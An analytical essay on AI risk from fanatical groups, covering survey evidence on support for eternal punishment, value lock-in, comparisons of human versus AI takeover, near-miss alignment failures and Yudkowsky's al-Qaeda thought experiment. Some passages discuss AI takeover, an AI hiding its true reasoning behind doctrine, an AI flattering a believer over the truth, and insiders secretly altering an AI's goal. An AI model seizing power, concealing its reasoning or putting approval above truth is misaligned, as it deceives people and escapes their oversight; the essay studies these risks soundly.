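These figures come from only 1,084 participants, about 35% of those surveyed. The researchers excluded everyone who failed either of two attention checks, did not report answering with complete honesty, or did not give a plausible age. To check consistency, they also compared each person's answer about eternal pain with their answer to an earlier question, which asked what percentage of people deserve extremely happy lives. They excluded anyone whose two answers added up to more than 110%, which allowed ten points for arithmetic mistakes. A stricter sample of 748 people gave similar but somewhat less retributive results.

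The exact figures are doubtful. Online participants often rush because they are paid by the task, and some may have treated a question about punishing evil people as a way to express their dislike of evil. Many answered inconsistently even after the exclusions. In Pakistan, 51% agreed that we should create hell, but only 25% agreed and also chose "Forever", and only 10.5% met all three conditions. Only 13% of the Pakistani sample had passed the checks, so Pakistan's low score may reflect careless answers rather than milder views.

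The comparison between countries is also weak. The British and American samples came from one recruitment company, and those from the other four countries came from another. Translation may have altered the questions. None of the samples was representative. For example, 39% of the Americans recruited through the first company were atheists or agnostics. In an American sample from the second company, the figure was about 14%, much closer to the results of representative surveys.

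Even if the true figure were a tenth of the survey's, it would be more than 1% of adults in each of these countries. But people may give answers they would never act on. The neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky, known for a compassionate view of human behaviour, has described in detail the torments he imagines for Hitler, but is adamant that he would not want to carry them out. Althaus and co-authors reply that a powerful AI could make acting on such a wish as easy as answering a survey, since the user would only have to tell it what they wanted.

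The participants were members of the public, so the survey gives only a hint of how common these views are among extremists. Agreement that we should create hell rose with scores for sadism (a correlation of 0.25) and with answers that suggest fanaticism, such as the belief that some sources of knowledge are always correct and no one should doubt them (0.32). These correlations are modest, and many people who scored high on one measure scored low on the other.

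### Hell in religious and secular thought

Most Christians and Muslims would reject building a hell. Both religions teach that God alone created hell and that judgment belongs to him, so trying to build one would be blasphemy. Althaus and co-authors know of no serious theologian who has ever proposed it. Many Christians believe that God will eventually save everyone or that unsaved souls will cease to exist, and Sufism, an old tradition within Islam, emphasises God's mercy.

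The danger comes from people who misread their religion or use it to excuse their own cruelty. ISIS fought for Dabiq partly because a prophecy mentioned it, and a fanatic might decide he had a duty to make scripture's descriptions of the afterlife come true. This is speculation, since nobody has had the means to try.

People can want eternal punishment without being religious. China had some of the highest rates of support for it in the survey, although most Chinese people are atheists or agnostics. A secular movement could reserve eternal punishment for "traitors" or "counterrevolutionaries". Some religions teach that punishment after death is temporary. In Hinduism and Buddhism, souls stay in Naraka, the nearest equivalent of hell, only until they have exhausted their bad karma.

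### Locking a doctrine in

A terrible regime does less harm if it soon falls. Value lock-in would rule that out by fixing one set of values in power so firmly that later people could not change it.

Totalitarian regimes have been hard to overthrow from within even without AI. Stalin and Mao held power until they died. Foreign armies removed the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge. The governments of North Korea and Iran had survived for decades when Althaus and co-authors wrote in early 2026. Mass protest has brought down many authoritarian governments, but most of these were less extreme or had already begun to reform.

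A superintelligence could watch everyone for such a regime, and its obedience would not depend on pay or morale. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* warns that even democratic countries could become autocratic once the economy and the army no longer need human labour. An extremist group would start with fewer scruples than a democracy, and if it ruled the whole world, no foreign army could remove it.

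Lock-in could also do harm if ordinary people controlled the AI. *The moral blind spot in AI governance* argues that aligning powerful AI with our current values could make present moral mistakes permanent. Slavery was legal in much of the world two centuries ago, and a society that had locked in its values then would have kept it. But most people today accept that their grandchildren may know better. A group that is certain of its doctrine would consider any later change a disaster, so it has every reason to lock that doctrine in deliberately.

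### Human takeover and AI takeover

The value of 0 for an uncontrolled AI may be too low. In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), a rough research note, Tom Davidson compared the world after an AI seized power for itself with the world after a person or small group used AI to seize power. He leaned towards thinking the AI's world would be less bad.

Davidson thought today's models were kinder, more honest and more patient than most people, and expected future ones to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person. Evolution rewarded our ancestors for being selfish when they could get away with it, but developers can watch a model constantly during training and try to reward only good behaviour.

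But typical AIs and typical people don't seize power, so we should compare the AIs and people that would. This could reverse the result. Suppose we score values so that humans average 0 with a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of 1. AIs average 1, but their standard deviation is 3 because we know so little about what they will want. If scores follow bell curves and only those below −1 seize power, the humans who do so average about −1.5 and the AIs about −2.8, even though AIs overall have better values than humans. These numbers are also invented, but Davidson drew a graph with the same shape.

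He then gave reasons to think the graph was too pessimistic about AI. Whether an AI seizes power may depend less on its ultimate goals than on whether it respects laws and accepts correction. Developers might fail to teach it restraint but still teach it to care about people. A takeover would then be strong evidence that the AI lacked restraint but only moderate evidence that its goals were bad.

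The kind of person who seizes absolute power also makes a human takeover worse. Such people are more likely than others to be narcissistic or ruthless, and they may act out of sadism or revenge, which an AI with strange goals would have no reason to do. Davidson also expected an AI capable of taking over to avoid stupid and harmful mistakes, although a human ruler could avoid them too by following an AI's advice. But he noted that a ruler who already had everything would have less practical reason to mistreat anyone.

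Davidson's main caveat was that future models may learn mostly from automated tasks, such as writing software, which reward productivity and not kindness. An AI that took over after such training might fill the future with efficiently completed projects that no human would value.

Readers raised this point in the online discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*. One thought its argument was right if alignment is easy but wrong if it is hard, because difficult alignment would make an AI takeover both more likely and worse. Another pointed out that neural networks trained by reward often learn goals different from those their trainers wanted. An AI with an unpredictable goal could easily cause human extinction, which almost no competent human wants. One reader said Davidson's own arguments had persuaded them that a human takeover would probably be better than an AI takeover.

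One commenter argued that nobody knows what people would do with unlimited power because nobody has ever had it. Hitler murdered millions but protected his inner circle, whose help he needed. If he could have replaced anyone with an AI he preferred, he might have killed more than 95% of humanity. Someone else replied that this would still be very different from extinction, because the survivors' descendants might build a better world. That hope is reasonable for an ordinary dictatorship, but it depends on the dictator failing to lock in his values.

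The debate is about whoever might seize power. With a known extremist group, we can judge what it wants from its doctrine and record instead of guessing from general facts about ambitious people. If it wants endless punishment, its success would be worse than almost any AI takeover. If it wants an oppressive state, whether its success would be worse depends on how good the AI's world would be. That group's intended world was worth 5 in the table. If an uncontrolled AI's world were worth 30, as an optimist about AI might think, the expected value would fall from 27.5 to 7.5 as the group's chance of controlling the AI, *p*, rose from 10% to 90%. Its technical skill would then make the expected outcome worse, even though its regime would be better than extinction.

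But an AI that escaped an extremist group might not be the fairly kind AI Davidson imagined. He is optimistic because developers put effort into making models good, and a group that trained its AI to hate would be doing the opposite. There would be more reason for hope if the group had stolen a model that kept its original character despite the group's training.

Bentham's Bulldog, a pseudonymous blogger, later went further than Davidson and argued that humanity should hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs that can change their values in response to moral arguments. People would choose which AIs to trust, so this is not a defence of AI takeover. The proposal would avoid the danger of a human ruler only if extremists did not choose the AIs.

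### Rulers who soften, die or quarrel

Human rulers usually want something from other people, such as love, admiration or fear, and they can't get it if everyone else is dead. One reader in the *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* discussion saw this as a reason to expect them to keep humanity alive. But survival is little comfort to people whose ruler wants them to live in fear.

*Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* makes the most hopeful case, arguing that competition for power corrupts people but completely secure power would improve them. Past rulers faced rivals who might kill them and their families, and their advisers were afraid to tell them the truth. Much of the suffering they caused came from greed, as in Leopold's Congo, or incompetence, as in Mao's famine. A ruler with a superintelligence would have no rivals, honest advice if he wanted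 it, and enough wealth to make everyone rich at almost no cost to himself. In the paper's view, most people feel more goodwill than ill will towards others, and over decades or centuries the goodwill would prevail.

The historical evidence for this is thin. The essay's main example is Russian serfdom, where nobles seem to have exploited their serfs mostly for money and rarely out of sadism, but the author says that everything he knows about the period came from asking AI models. One reader also objected that a person who hurts others for a small profit is already bad, and that removing the profit would not make him good. In the discussion of an online debate with the writer cousin_it that led to the essay, another reader doubted that comfort leads to moral progress. People often improve because something in their lives has gone wrong. If an AI gave a three-year-old everything he asked for,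 he would probably not grow up to be wise.

The essay also puts the chance of a truly horrible outcome from a single ruler at 1% to 10%, and the chance of a good or very good one at 90% to 99%. If we value a good outcome at 100 and a horrible one at −1,000, as in the table, the expected value is 89 when the chance of a horrible outcome is 1% and −10 when it is 10%. It reaches zero at about 9%. The essay's estimate is for the people most likely to gain control of advanced AI today, and the chance of a horrible outcome would surely be higher under an extremist leader.

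The argument has a more specific weakness when applied to fanatics. Wealth would satisfy greed and remove the need to exploit anyone, but it would not satisfy a wish to see the wicked suffer. A ruler who bore most people no ill will could give 99% of humanity wonderful lives and still condemn the other 1%, which today would be about 80 million people. Some fanatics might lose their hatred after many years of safety, though whether reflection would change their values is a separate question. The essay itself warns that secure power would make a ruler's values more coherent, which would be very bad if they were already mostly harmful.

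Leaders' deaths and disagreements among members have limited past movements more reliably than kindness has. Death might not end the rule of a leader with a superintelligence, but the movement could still split, as the Bolsheviks did when Stalin turned on Trotsky. If several people had to agree before an AI acted, the more moderate ones could block the worst orders. This safeguard is weaker in a group whose members share a hatred, and it disappears if the AI obeys only one of them.

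### A permanent share of the world

Althaus and co-authors think an extremist group could plausibly hold part of the world forever without ever ruling all of it. Power might stay divided because several companies and countries are developing advanced AI at once, and nuclear weapons already make conquest dangerous. In January 2026, forecasters on Metaculus, a prediction website, gave a 74% chance that transformative AI would leave power divided among several actors, up from 67% the previous August.

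A small fanatical state today can harm only the people within its reach, but if humanity spreads into space, even a small share of the future could contain far more people than have ever lived. Suppose fanatics control a fraction *f* of the future, and that value adds up in proportion to each side's share. The total is (1 − *f*) × 100 + *f* × *B*, where 100 is the value of a good future and *B* is the value of a future under the fanatics alone. If *f* is 1% and *B* is −1,000, the total is 89, which is still excellent on this scale. If *B* is −10,000, the total is −1, because the harm in the 1% slightly outweighs all the good in the rest. Many people would also reject adding up value this way, because they think no amount of happiness elsewhere can make up for torture.

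Other powers might not rescue the victims. North Korea has an economy of only about $30 billion, but outsiders leave its prison camps alone partly because they would suffer such heavy losses in an attack. If future technology favours defence, even a much stronger civilisation might be unable to invade without unacceptable losses. It might also choose not to invade, since its people may think they have no right to interfere in another society, or doubt that minds inside a computer really suffer. Governments have also helped fanatical regimes against a common enemy, as the Western Allies helped Stalin against Hitler.

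A group with the skill to control its AI could keep its share of the world indefinitely, whereas a group whose AI destroyed its own territory would soon lose its share, and might do little damage elsewhere if others could contain the AI. A group could therefore be dangerous without building the first or most powerful superintelligence. Althaus and co-authors nevertheless warn against trying to eliminate every fanatical group whatever the consequences, because that attitude could start a terrible war.

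### Near misses

So far this report has treated control as all or nothing, but an AI might do almost what its builders wanted, like the imagined AI that learned to punish enemies but not to spare the repentant. The essayist Brian Tomasik calls this a near miss on his website, Reducing Suffering, and warns that some near misses could cause astronomical suffering.

A small version of this happened at OpenAI in 2019. Researchers were training a language model to write text that people would rate highly, but a programming error reversed the sign of the reward. The error also reversed a second part of the calculation, and this second reversal kept the text fluent. Overnight the model learned to write coherent text of the kind people had rated worst, most of it sexually explicit. If the error had reversed only the reward, the model would probably have written gibberish.

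Reducing Suffering compares the effect to a Laffer curve, on which tax revenue first rises and then falls as the tax rate goes up. As alignment improves, the expected amount of suffering could also rise before it falls. Suppose a well-meaning company has to get two things right, making its AI care about people and teaching it what is good for them, and has the same chance *s* of succeeding at each. If both fail, everyone dies and the value is 0. If both succeed, the value is 100. If only one succeeds, suppose that the result is a near miss worth −300. The expected value is then

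100*s*² − 300 × 2*s*(1 − *s*) = 700*s*² − 600*s*.

This falls as *s* rises from zero, reaches its lowest point of about −129 when *s* is 43%, and becomes positive only when *s* passes 86%. A company with middling skill would therefore do more harm than one with none. The result depends entirely on the invented −300 and on counting every partial success as a disaster. If most near misses were only disappointing, more skill would help from the start. One reader in the *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* discussion took that view, suggesting that an AI that narrowly missed being aligned would probably keep some human values and rule better because of them.

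A near miss could also produce a cruel world that nobody asked for. Althaus and co-authors imagine a believer who expects paradise and hell to exist but leaves both to God. A superintelligence that prioritized his approval over the truth might create them so that the world matched his beliefs, and might even present itself as God. This could happen even if the believer were not violent.

For a group that wants endless punishment, near misses could be better or worse than success. Its AI might punish the group's enemies for a limited time or only pretend to punish them, but it might also torment believers. Suppose a near miss of this last kind is worth −1,500, full success is worth −1,000, and the group also has to get two things right. The expected value then falls to −1,125 when *s* is 75%, and recovers only to −1,000 when the group is certain to succeed. Raising *s* from 75% to 100% would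 spare some of the group's own members, but its enemies would still suffer everything it had planned.

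## Whether caution would be enough

More skill makes a group with a terrible goal more dangerous, unless something leads the group to doubt the goal. In the second half of his answer about al-Qaeda, Yudkowsky imagined terrorists who had both such doubts and the skill to control an AI. He argued that humanity might survive even if such terrorists built the first superintelligence.

### Advice for an enemy

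Yudkowsky supposed that the terrorists were brilliant enough to solve the technical side of alignment. They had studied evolutionary psychology and the mathematics of decisions, and they feared mistakes enough to keep checking their work. He then supposed that they were also morally cautious. They would still reduce Israel and the United States to ash and subordinate women to men, but they were afraid of ruining a future in which Islam spreads across the galaxies. They did not want later Muslim scholars to look at their AI in horror.

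One of the terrorists asks the others to imagine an atheistic American Jew writing a superintelligence. What could they tell him so that even he would not ruin the future of Islam? The terrorist says they should follow that advice themselves, whatever it is, "for we too are sinners".

One terrorist suggests telling the man building the AI to study the Qur'an and do what it says. A colleague objects that he would never take this advice, and might misinterpret the book if he did. They need advice general enough to correct fundamental errors that a person doesn't know he is making. To persuade him, they could point out that he would want them to follow the same advice. Another terrorist objects that such a man would only build an AI to crush Islam. One of the others replies that they have to imagine an unusually careful man, because a careless one would fill the solar system with American music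 videos.

Yudkowsky then imagines what the terrorists would tell him to do with his own AI. They would not want him to trust his present opinions, so they would ask him to defer to what he would want if he knew more and thought longer. They might still fear that he would keep his old mistakes, so they would ask him to include what everyone else in the world would want too. They could not ask him to include only Muslims, because he would refuse. This reasoning leads to his own proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, for both their AI and his.

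The terrorists can accept this because they think everyone would come to agree with them after long education and argument. Only about a quarter of humanity is Muslim, so they would ask the AI to consider what people would believe by then rather than their first reactions. But most Muslims reject al-Qaeda's programme. A group that counted only its own supporters would start with far less than a quarter of humanity and would have more reason to refuse.

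### Careful engineering for a terrible purpose

Almost all the reassurance in this story comes from the terrorists' moral caution. A group with only technical caution could build an AI to find and punish apostates without ever asking whether anyone should punish them. Its engineers would test the AI on thousands of invented cases, discover that it sometimes arrests believers who missed prayers because they were ill, correct the fault and test again. They would install a switch that lets their leader stop the AI, and ask a second team to look for ways it might disobey him. This is good engineering, but it would make the group's persecution of apostates more accurate.

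Moral caution would change other parts of the project. The group might imprison apostates instead of killing them, so that it could release them if it changed its mind. It might give someone outside the movement the power to stop the AI, or make the AI's authority expire after ten years. A group with only technical caution would not think of such provisions, but the AI might ignore them if the engineering were poor, so the group would need both kinds of caution.

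Yudkowsky had once been a strict libertarian who opposed even the smallest interference with a person without consent, but he had since become unsure. He designed his proposal around the wishes of humanity as a whole, while admitting that this was wrong if libertarianism was correct. He chose this design because it left more room to recover from a mistake. Humanity could later choose to let individuals go their own way, whereas nobody could have reversed a design that started with separate individuals.

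Believers can also limit their caution to how they interpret their doctrine. The terrorist who worries about misreading the Qur'an, for example, does not doubt the Qur'an itself. A group with this attitude might let a council of its own future scholars revise the AI's orders. The council could correct some errors and perhaps gradually soften the movement, but the people the movement persecuted would have no say. The terrorists in the story start with this narrower caution, and they would not reach a rule that protects outsiders if they were unwilling to compare themselves with their enemy.

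### Whether skill brings humility

Yudkowsky introduced moral caution as an extra assumption, but he thought technical skill would already make the terrorists somewhat cautious. He was confident that nobody clever enough to solve the technical problem would simply write down a few great moral principles for an AI. Such people would have learned how complicated human values are and how easily people fool themselves, and they might apply some of this to their own beliefs.

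His own history offers a little support. At sixteen he believed that an AI would turn out well if he made it powerful enough. He didn't acknowledge that there was a problem until he was twenty, and his first question then was what would happen if the programmers made a mistake. But he did not belong to a violent movement, and admitting the error had much milder consequences for him than it would have for a member of al-Qaeda.

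Fanatics can also keep their technical work separate from their doctrine, as Soviet physicists did. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* calls this "pragmatic compartmentalization" and suggests that a fanatic's AI might learn the same habit, repeating the doctrine to its user while reasoning from evidence in private. Even a very intelligent AI might therefore never tell the group that their beliefs were wrong.

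The link between skill and humility may also be weaker now than it looked in 2004. Yudkowsky expected the technical solution to require a deep theory of minds and goals. Developers now train models on examples and ratings, and an engineer can become good at this without examining his own morals. If a company solved alignment and extremists stole the method, the extremists would have the solution without learning the lessons that might have humbled its inventors.

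### Believers who are certain

A person who is certain of a revelation can easily dismiss the role reversal. The terrorists give up on "follow the Qur'an" because their enemy would reject it, but people often reject good advice. A doctor doesn't begin to doubt that smoking is harmful because a patient refuses to stop. Such a believer could say that the American needs general advice because he is wrong, while believers are right and need only scripture. Yudkowsky's terrorist avoids this reply by admitting that he is a sinner too, but a complete fanatic would not admit any fault in his doctrine.

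Althaus and co-authors point out that someone who believes in absolute divine revelation sees no room for improving on it and would regard any change as heresy. They quote Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who predicted in 2023 that some people would want an AI "to help me promote that religion, not to help me question it".

Other methods of building doubt into an AI have the same weakness. Dale and Saad favour a parliamentary approach in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*. In the usual version of a moral parliament, each moral theory gets seats in proportion to how likely it is to be correct, and the delegates bargain over what to do. This protects minority views if the builders are uncertain, but fanatics would give every seat to their own theory.

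Certainty could occasionally make the terrorists' conclusion easier to accept. A missionary movement may believe that people reject its message only because they don't understand it. If so, it should expect everyone to convert once they know more, and it loses nothing by letting the AI find out whether they would. But this reasoning applies only to doctrines that treat unbelief as ignorance. Nazis did not think that Jews would become acceptable by learning more. Efilists might doubt that even a well-informed humanity would vote for its own extinction.

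### Is a cautious extremist still an extremist?

Yudkowsky's terrorists resemble the "Bayesian Nazi" whom Althaus and co-authors imagine, since they too could still change their minds. How much their doubt would protect anyone depends on how they weigh it. Let *c* be a group's confidence that its doctrine is right, *L* the loss, by its own standards, if it enforces a mistaken doctrine forever, and *K* the cost of leaving room for correction. The group should leave that room if

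(1 − *c*) × *L* > *K*.

Suppose *L* is 1,000 and *K* is 5. A group that is 99% sure of its doctrine expects to save 10 by leaving room for correction, which is more than *K*, so it should leave room. A group that is completely sure expects to save nothing, so it should not, however large *L* becomes. Even a very small doubt can therefore matter a great deal when a decision is permanent. It matters much less for smaller decisions, so the same 1% doubt might not stop the group from planting a bomb.

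This may explain how the terrorists could be cautious about an AI and still want to destroy two countries. They are extremists because they pursue their doctrine by violence, but they have doubts, so they are not complete fanatics. When they decide to count everyone's wishes equally, they give outsiders an equal standing in the most important decision anyone will ever make that they deny them in everything else.

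It is hard to imagine a real group staying both violent and this cautious for long. Killing is permanent too, and a person who worries that future scholars will be horrified by his AI could easily start to wonder what they will think of his bombs. The terrorists might then give up violence and no longer be extremists, or they might stop asking such questions and lose the caution that made them relatively safe.

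### Looking at the result

The terrorists' plan works only if they let it run, and they would probably want to see the predicted outcome first. Yudkowsky's general safety rule was to trust nothing until you have seen that it works better than you do. He also considered appointing a "Last Judge", a tolerant person who would look at the AI's predicted outcome and answer only yes or no.

He was nervous about letting al-Qaeda do this. If the theory turned out to require a Last Judge, he would advise the terrorists to set up many safeguards, because he didn't want them to discover that everyone would end up an atheist. He would rather they kept picturing the triumph of Islam and weren't tempted to meddle.

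Here technical caution works against moral caution. Engineers who have tested everything else will also want to check the future the AI predicts. If that future doesn't include their faith, they will conclude that the AI is faulty, and they could be right, since a faulty AI might also predict such a future. A well-meaning company would face the same difficulty if its AI predicted a world that appalled its staff.

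Yudkowsky answered that horror at an AI's conclusions is poor evidence of a fault in the AI. He thought that even most American abolitionists of 1800 would have been horrified by the interracial marriages of 2000. He therefore thought programmers should be allowed to stop the AI before they set it irrevocably in motion, but not to adjust its conclusions.

Programmers who can reject an AI design and start again often enough can still steer the outcome. Yudkowsky would let them try about three designs, which he counted as 1.6 bits of influence over the future, where one bit is a single yes-or-no choice. The number of bits is the base-two logarithm of the number of designs, so sixteen designs would give them four bits. Suppose that one design in a thousand predicted the worldwide victory of al-Qaeda's doctrine. A group that rejected designs until it found that one would have used about ten bits,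 and its AI would express the group's wishes almost as surely as if the group had programmed them in.

Yudkowsky's advice is also uncomfortable because he hoped the terrorists would accept, without checking, a result they might reject if they saw it. They would presumably like him to build his own AI the same way, sure that it would lead to a humane and tolerant world and never checking whether it would. He shouldn't expect them to agree to this if he would refuse it himself.

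### A cautious engineer and a certain leader

In the story, the whole team joins in the thought experiment. In a real extremist group, the engineer might be killed for suggesting that they learn from an American Jew. Althaus and co-authors point out that members of such groups prove their loyalty partly by punishing the slightest dissent. The engineer's doubts would therefore affect the outcome only if he acted on them by himself.

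He might have considerable power to do so. If he were one of the few people who understood the system, he could leave, warn outsiders or quietly make the AI fail. He could also change its goal without telling the leader. Readers of *What I Think, If Not Why* worried about similar behaviour in a well-meaning project. One asked what would happen if an insider threatened to go public unless the others changed the design. Another thought that a programmer who cared enough to keep the project secret would also care enough to kill to prevent a mistake. A third replied that such a person would make a poor teammate because he might misinterpret his colleagues' actions.

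The role reversal helps to sort these choices. A rule that engineers should secretly replace any goal they consider wicked would suit the cautious man in al-Qaeda, but it would equally suit a fanatic inside a decent company. A rule that engineers should refuse to continue is much safer when a fanatic follows it, because he might delay something useful but could not impose his own doctrine on the future.

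A cautious leader with dogmatic followers would depend on people who might regard his doubts as treason, unless he already controlled the AI.

### When rivals leave no time

Caution takes time, and a group may believe that its enemies are about to finish first. A reader of *What I Think, If Not Why* predicted that anyone who disliked one AI project would start another to beat it, and that each would put safety aside to finish "before those damn commies do".

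Suppose a group considers losing to its enemy as bad as enforcing a mistaken doctrine forever, and caution would raise the enemy's chance of finishing first by *r*. Caution is then worthwhile, roughly, only if the group's doubt about its doctrine, 1 − *c*, is greater than *r*. A group that is 90% sure of its doctrine has only 10% doubt, so it will abandon caution if caution would raise the enemy's chance by 20 percentage points. Even people with real doubts may therefore build as though they had none, and a group that thinks its enemy is purely evil will consider losing even worse.

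Yudkowsky hoped that careful groups could avoid this. He compared their situation to the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two people does better by betraying the other, though both do better if neither betrays than if both do. A determined altruist, he wrote, can always find a way to cooperate. He said he didn't know whether projects would have anything left to fight over, leaving aside those that wanted to rule the world and those that never feared being wrong. A reply to *The goal should be to cause the future to be great* gives a reason to think they would, as it denies that all human values converge on reflection.

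Even groups that could reach an agreement would have to believe each other. Althaus and co-authors think people find fanatics' threats more credible than their promises, because someone a fanatic has called evil will doubt the fanatic's offer of friendship. A group that had recently become cautious would still have its old reputation, so its enemies might mistake a sincere offer to slow down for a trick.

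### Phil Goetz and other critics

Phil Goetz, who commented as Phil_Goetz6, called Yudkowsky's treatment of the al-Qaeda example unconvincing. He later conceded that he should have explained why. In other comments in the same discussion, he attacked the proposal that the terrorists are supposed to reach, which suggests why he was unconvinced.

Goetz thought that values had developed well through evolution and through competition between groups that held different ones. Coherent extrapolated volition would end this competition and replace it with one person's theory of how values should develop. He compared it to replacing several good solutions to a problem with their average, without testing whether the average was any good. He also thought the programmers' own philosophy would be very hard to escape, because any method, however abstract, would still be "primates telling superintelligences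 what's good".

Another reader answered that a collection of competing AIs would only add randomness. Goetz replied that people can do without the randomness only once they understand what evolution has been searching for, and that Yudkowsky did not understand it. Goetz also asked whether an AI following the proposal could decide to abandon it. Yudkowsky's 2004 text allows for this, since it describes the method as a starting point that humanity's wishes could replace.

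Goetz's faith in competition is hard to share when one competitor is an extremist group with a superintelligence, because ruthlessness often helps competitors win. But his objection exposes a gap in the story. The terrorists look for advice that anyone could accept, and the advice they settle on is the design that Yudkowsky already favoured. If Goetz had written the dialogue, the terrorists might have told their enemy to let many AIs with different values compete, while Dale and Saad might have had them recommend a parliament.

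The terrorists would probably think first of a simpler rule, that whoever builds a superintelligence must not use it to exterminate or torture the other side's people. This is the most urgent thing to ask of an enemy who is about to build one. The enemy would want the same in return, so the rule passes the test immediately, and neither side needs a theory of what humanity would want.

Yudkowsky resisted putting such rules into an AI at the start. He thought that if he wrote down ten inalienable rights, he would get at least three wrong, and that the terrorists would sharply advise him against trying. They might well object to most of his list, but they would have good reason to keep a ban on exterminating them. Althaus and co-authors suggest a compromise that gives everyone a voice in shaping the future but rules out some outcomes.

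A few firm prohibitions might also restrain people who have no moral doubts. *Ethical Injunctions* discusses things you should not do "even if they seem to be the right thing to do". Such a rule applies however certain a person feels, so he can keep it without having any doubts. But it would have to come from within his doctrine, or he would see no reason to obey it.

### A test for the builder

The thought experiment appears in Yudkowsky's essay, in a part about not giving people a motive to fight over an AI. He used it to find a rule for himself, not to forecast what al-Qaeda would do. He asked what he would tell terrorists who were programming a superintelligence and honestly wanted to get it right, and resolved to follow that advice.

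Yudkowsky used a character called Dennis to make the same point. Dennis thinks he ought to own the world. Yudkowsky asks everyone else how to respond, and says he will delete the adviser's name from any answer. People who would like to own the world themselves can then no longer say so, and have to recommend a general policy. A policy of giving the world to whoever asks for it would give it to Dennis.

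*Archimedes's Chronophone* describes a similar puzzle, in which you can speak to the ancient Greek mathematician through a device that will not transmit ideas too far ahead of his time. If you recommend votes for women, he hears advice to install a virtuous tyrant such as Hiero II, who gave Syracuse fifty years of peace. You can't help him by reciting the conclusions your own society approves of, just as the terrorists can't help their enemy by reciting theirs. In both puzzles, the adviser has to find a way of thinking that corrects mistakes.

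A company can use the thought experiment today to test its own plan for AI, whether or not cautious terrorists exist. Suppose it plans to write down its principles carefully and train an AI to follow them. Al-Qaeda would gladly follow the same plan with its own principles. The company could reply that its principles are better, and it would probably be right, but al-Qaeda would say the same about its own. The plan becomes easier to defend if the principles also give outsiders a way to correct the AI, because the company would want al-Qaeda's version to include that too.

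The test is useful for people who do not think of themselves as extremists. The sociology student who criticised *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* warned about confident worldviews whose holders consider them rational, universal and benevolent. AI developers may hold such a worldview, and they are much closer than al-Qaeda to building a superintelligence.

Passing the test would not make a builder neutral, because someone who designs a fair system may still have to force it on people who never agreed to it. Robin Hanson objected that even Yudkowsky's proposal expressed its designer's own preferences. Yudkowsky answered, in the discussion of *What I Think, If Not Why*, that dividing a pie into three shares is still morally different from seizing all of it. He added that one might as well call George Washington a tyrant who happened to want democracy. Another reader pointed out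 that Washington had crushed the Whiskey Rebellion, a revolt by farmers against paying for the new government's debts.

Hanson later complained more broadly that people worried about AI want too much control over the values that will steer the future. In his essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith found parts of this implausible but thought it pointed to a real discomfort. The role reversal reduces that discomfort but doesn't remove it, because someone still has to decide what counts as fair advice and then build the machine.

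### Not building it

If most people could give an enemy one piece of advice about building a superintelligence, they would tell him not to build it. He might agree if they stopped too. The terrorists never consider this, because the story begins after they have decided to build one.

Yudkowsky accepted that programmers who disliked where their project was heading could always halt it, and he thought humanity would then be no worse off than before. In 2004 he did not want everyone to rely on this, because he expected somebody careless to build a superintelligence eventually. By 2025 he and Nate Soares were asking the whole world to stop trying to build one.

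Some extremists could reach the same conclusion from their own doctrines, without any moral doubt. Kaczynski wanted to destroy industrial civilisation, so he is very unlikely to have wanted a superintelligence to run it. Believers who expect God to end the world at a time he chooses have no need to end it themselves. A Christian or Muslim who was certain that building a hell would be blasphemy would have a strong reason not to build one.

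But the prohibition is narrow. A group could refuse to build a hell and still use an AI to conquer its neighbours. A leader might also claim that God had chosen him to punish the wicked, much as Asahara came to believe that Aum Shinrikyo had to start the apocalypse.

Other doctrines make waiting seem morally wrong. Lenin's followers seized power at the first good opportunity, even though their belief that history was on their side might have justified patience. An efilist thinks that every year of delay adds to the suffering of billions of creatures, so he could admit that his AI might go wrong and still feel that he had no right to wait.

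## Whether extremist values would change on reflection

The cautious terrorists in Yudkowsky's story, who already had doubts, choose an AI that would serve people's extrapolated volition instead of their present wishes. Such an AI might also restrain a group without doubts, if its members would reject their doctrine after learning more and thinking longer. People disagree about whether they would, and the answer depends partly on how the AI extrapolates.

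### How an AI would extrapolate people's wishes

Yudkowsky described extrapolation as a kind of prediction. The AI would model a person's mind, work out what that person would want after certain improvements, and act on the result. It would not have to change or persuade the real person.

One improvement is more knowledge. If Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, a helpful AI would give him box B. Another is thinking faster, which amounts to thinking for longer. Fred has an elaborate plan for reaching a banana with ropes and sticks, but after another week's thought he would see a much simpler one. The AI would also consider what kind of person Fred wishes he were, so that it did not serve impulses he would rather not have. Finally, it would model people growing up together, because company and argument change people, and someone who made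 every decision alone in a padded cell would turn out differently.

Predicting what everyone alive would want on reflection would produce billions of predictions, and the AI would act only where they largely agreed. Yudkowsky expects nearly everyone to agree that an AI should not turn them into paperclips, but not to agree on the best pizza toppings. The AI should therefore prevent people from being turned into paperclips and let them choose their own toppings.

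Three measures tell the AI how far to trust a prediction:

- Spread is unpredictability. If there is a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow, your volition has spread.
- Muddle is self-contradiction. You would refuse the banana if you got it and complain if you didn't.
- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to you now. At a short distance you would readily agree with it. At a medium distance you would need long education and argument, after which it would seem obvious. At a long distance you would find it incomprehensible.

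All three should weaken a "yes" faster than a "no". Yudkowsky imagined that our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. This would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but a fairly good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. It should take much more agreement to impose an outcome than to block it, because blocking one narrow outcome leaves almost every other future open, while imposing one closes off almost all of them. If the predictions were too chaotic, the AI should stop and call a programmer instead of guessing.

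### A minority that wants eternal punishment

In an example with invented numbers, extrapolation leaves 10% of humanity still wanting very strongly to have its enemies punished forever, while the other 90% mildly objects. Yudkowsky gave no formula for weighing the two sides, but a crude one illustrates his rules. It multiplies each side's share of the population by the strength of its wish, set at 8 for the minority and 0.5 for the majority. Spread, muddle and distance then cut the support to a quarter of its original value, but the objection only to four-fifths.

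| Whose wishes count | Support | Objection | Does the AI punish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, in a simple sum | 0.8 | 0.45 | Yes |
| Everyone, after the cuts | 0.2 | 0.36 | No |
| The minority alone, after the cuts | 2 | 0 | Yes |

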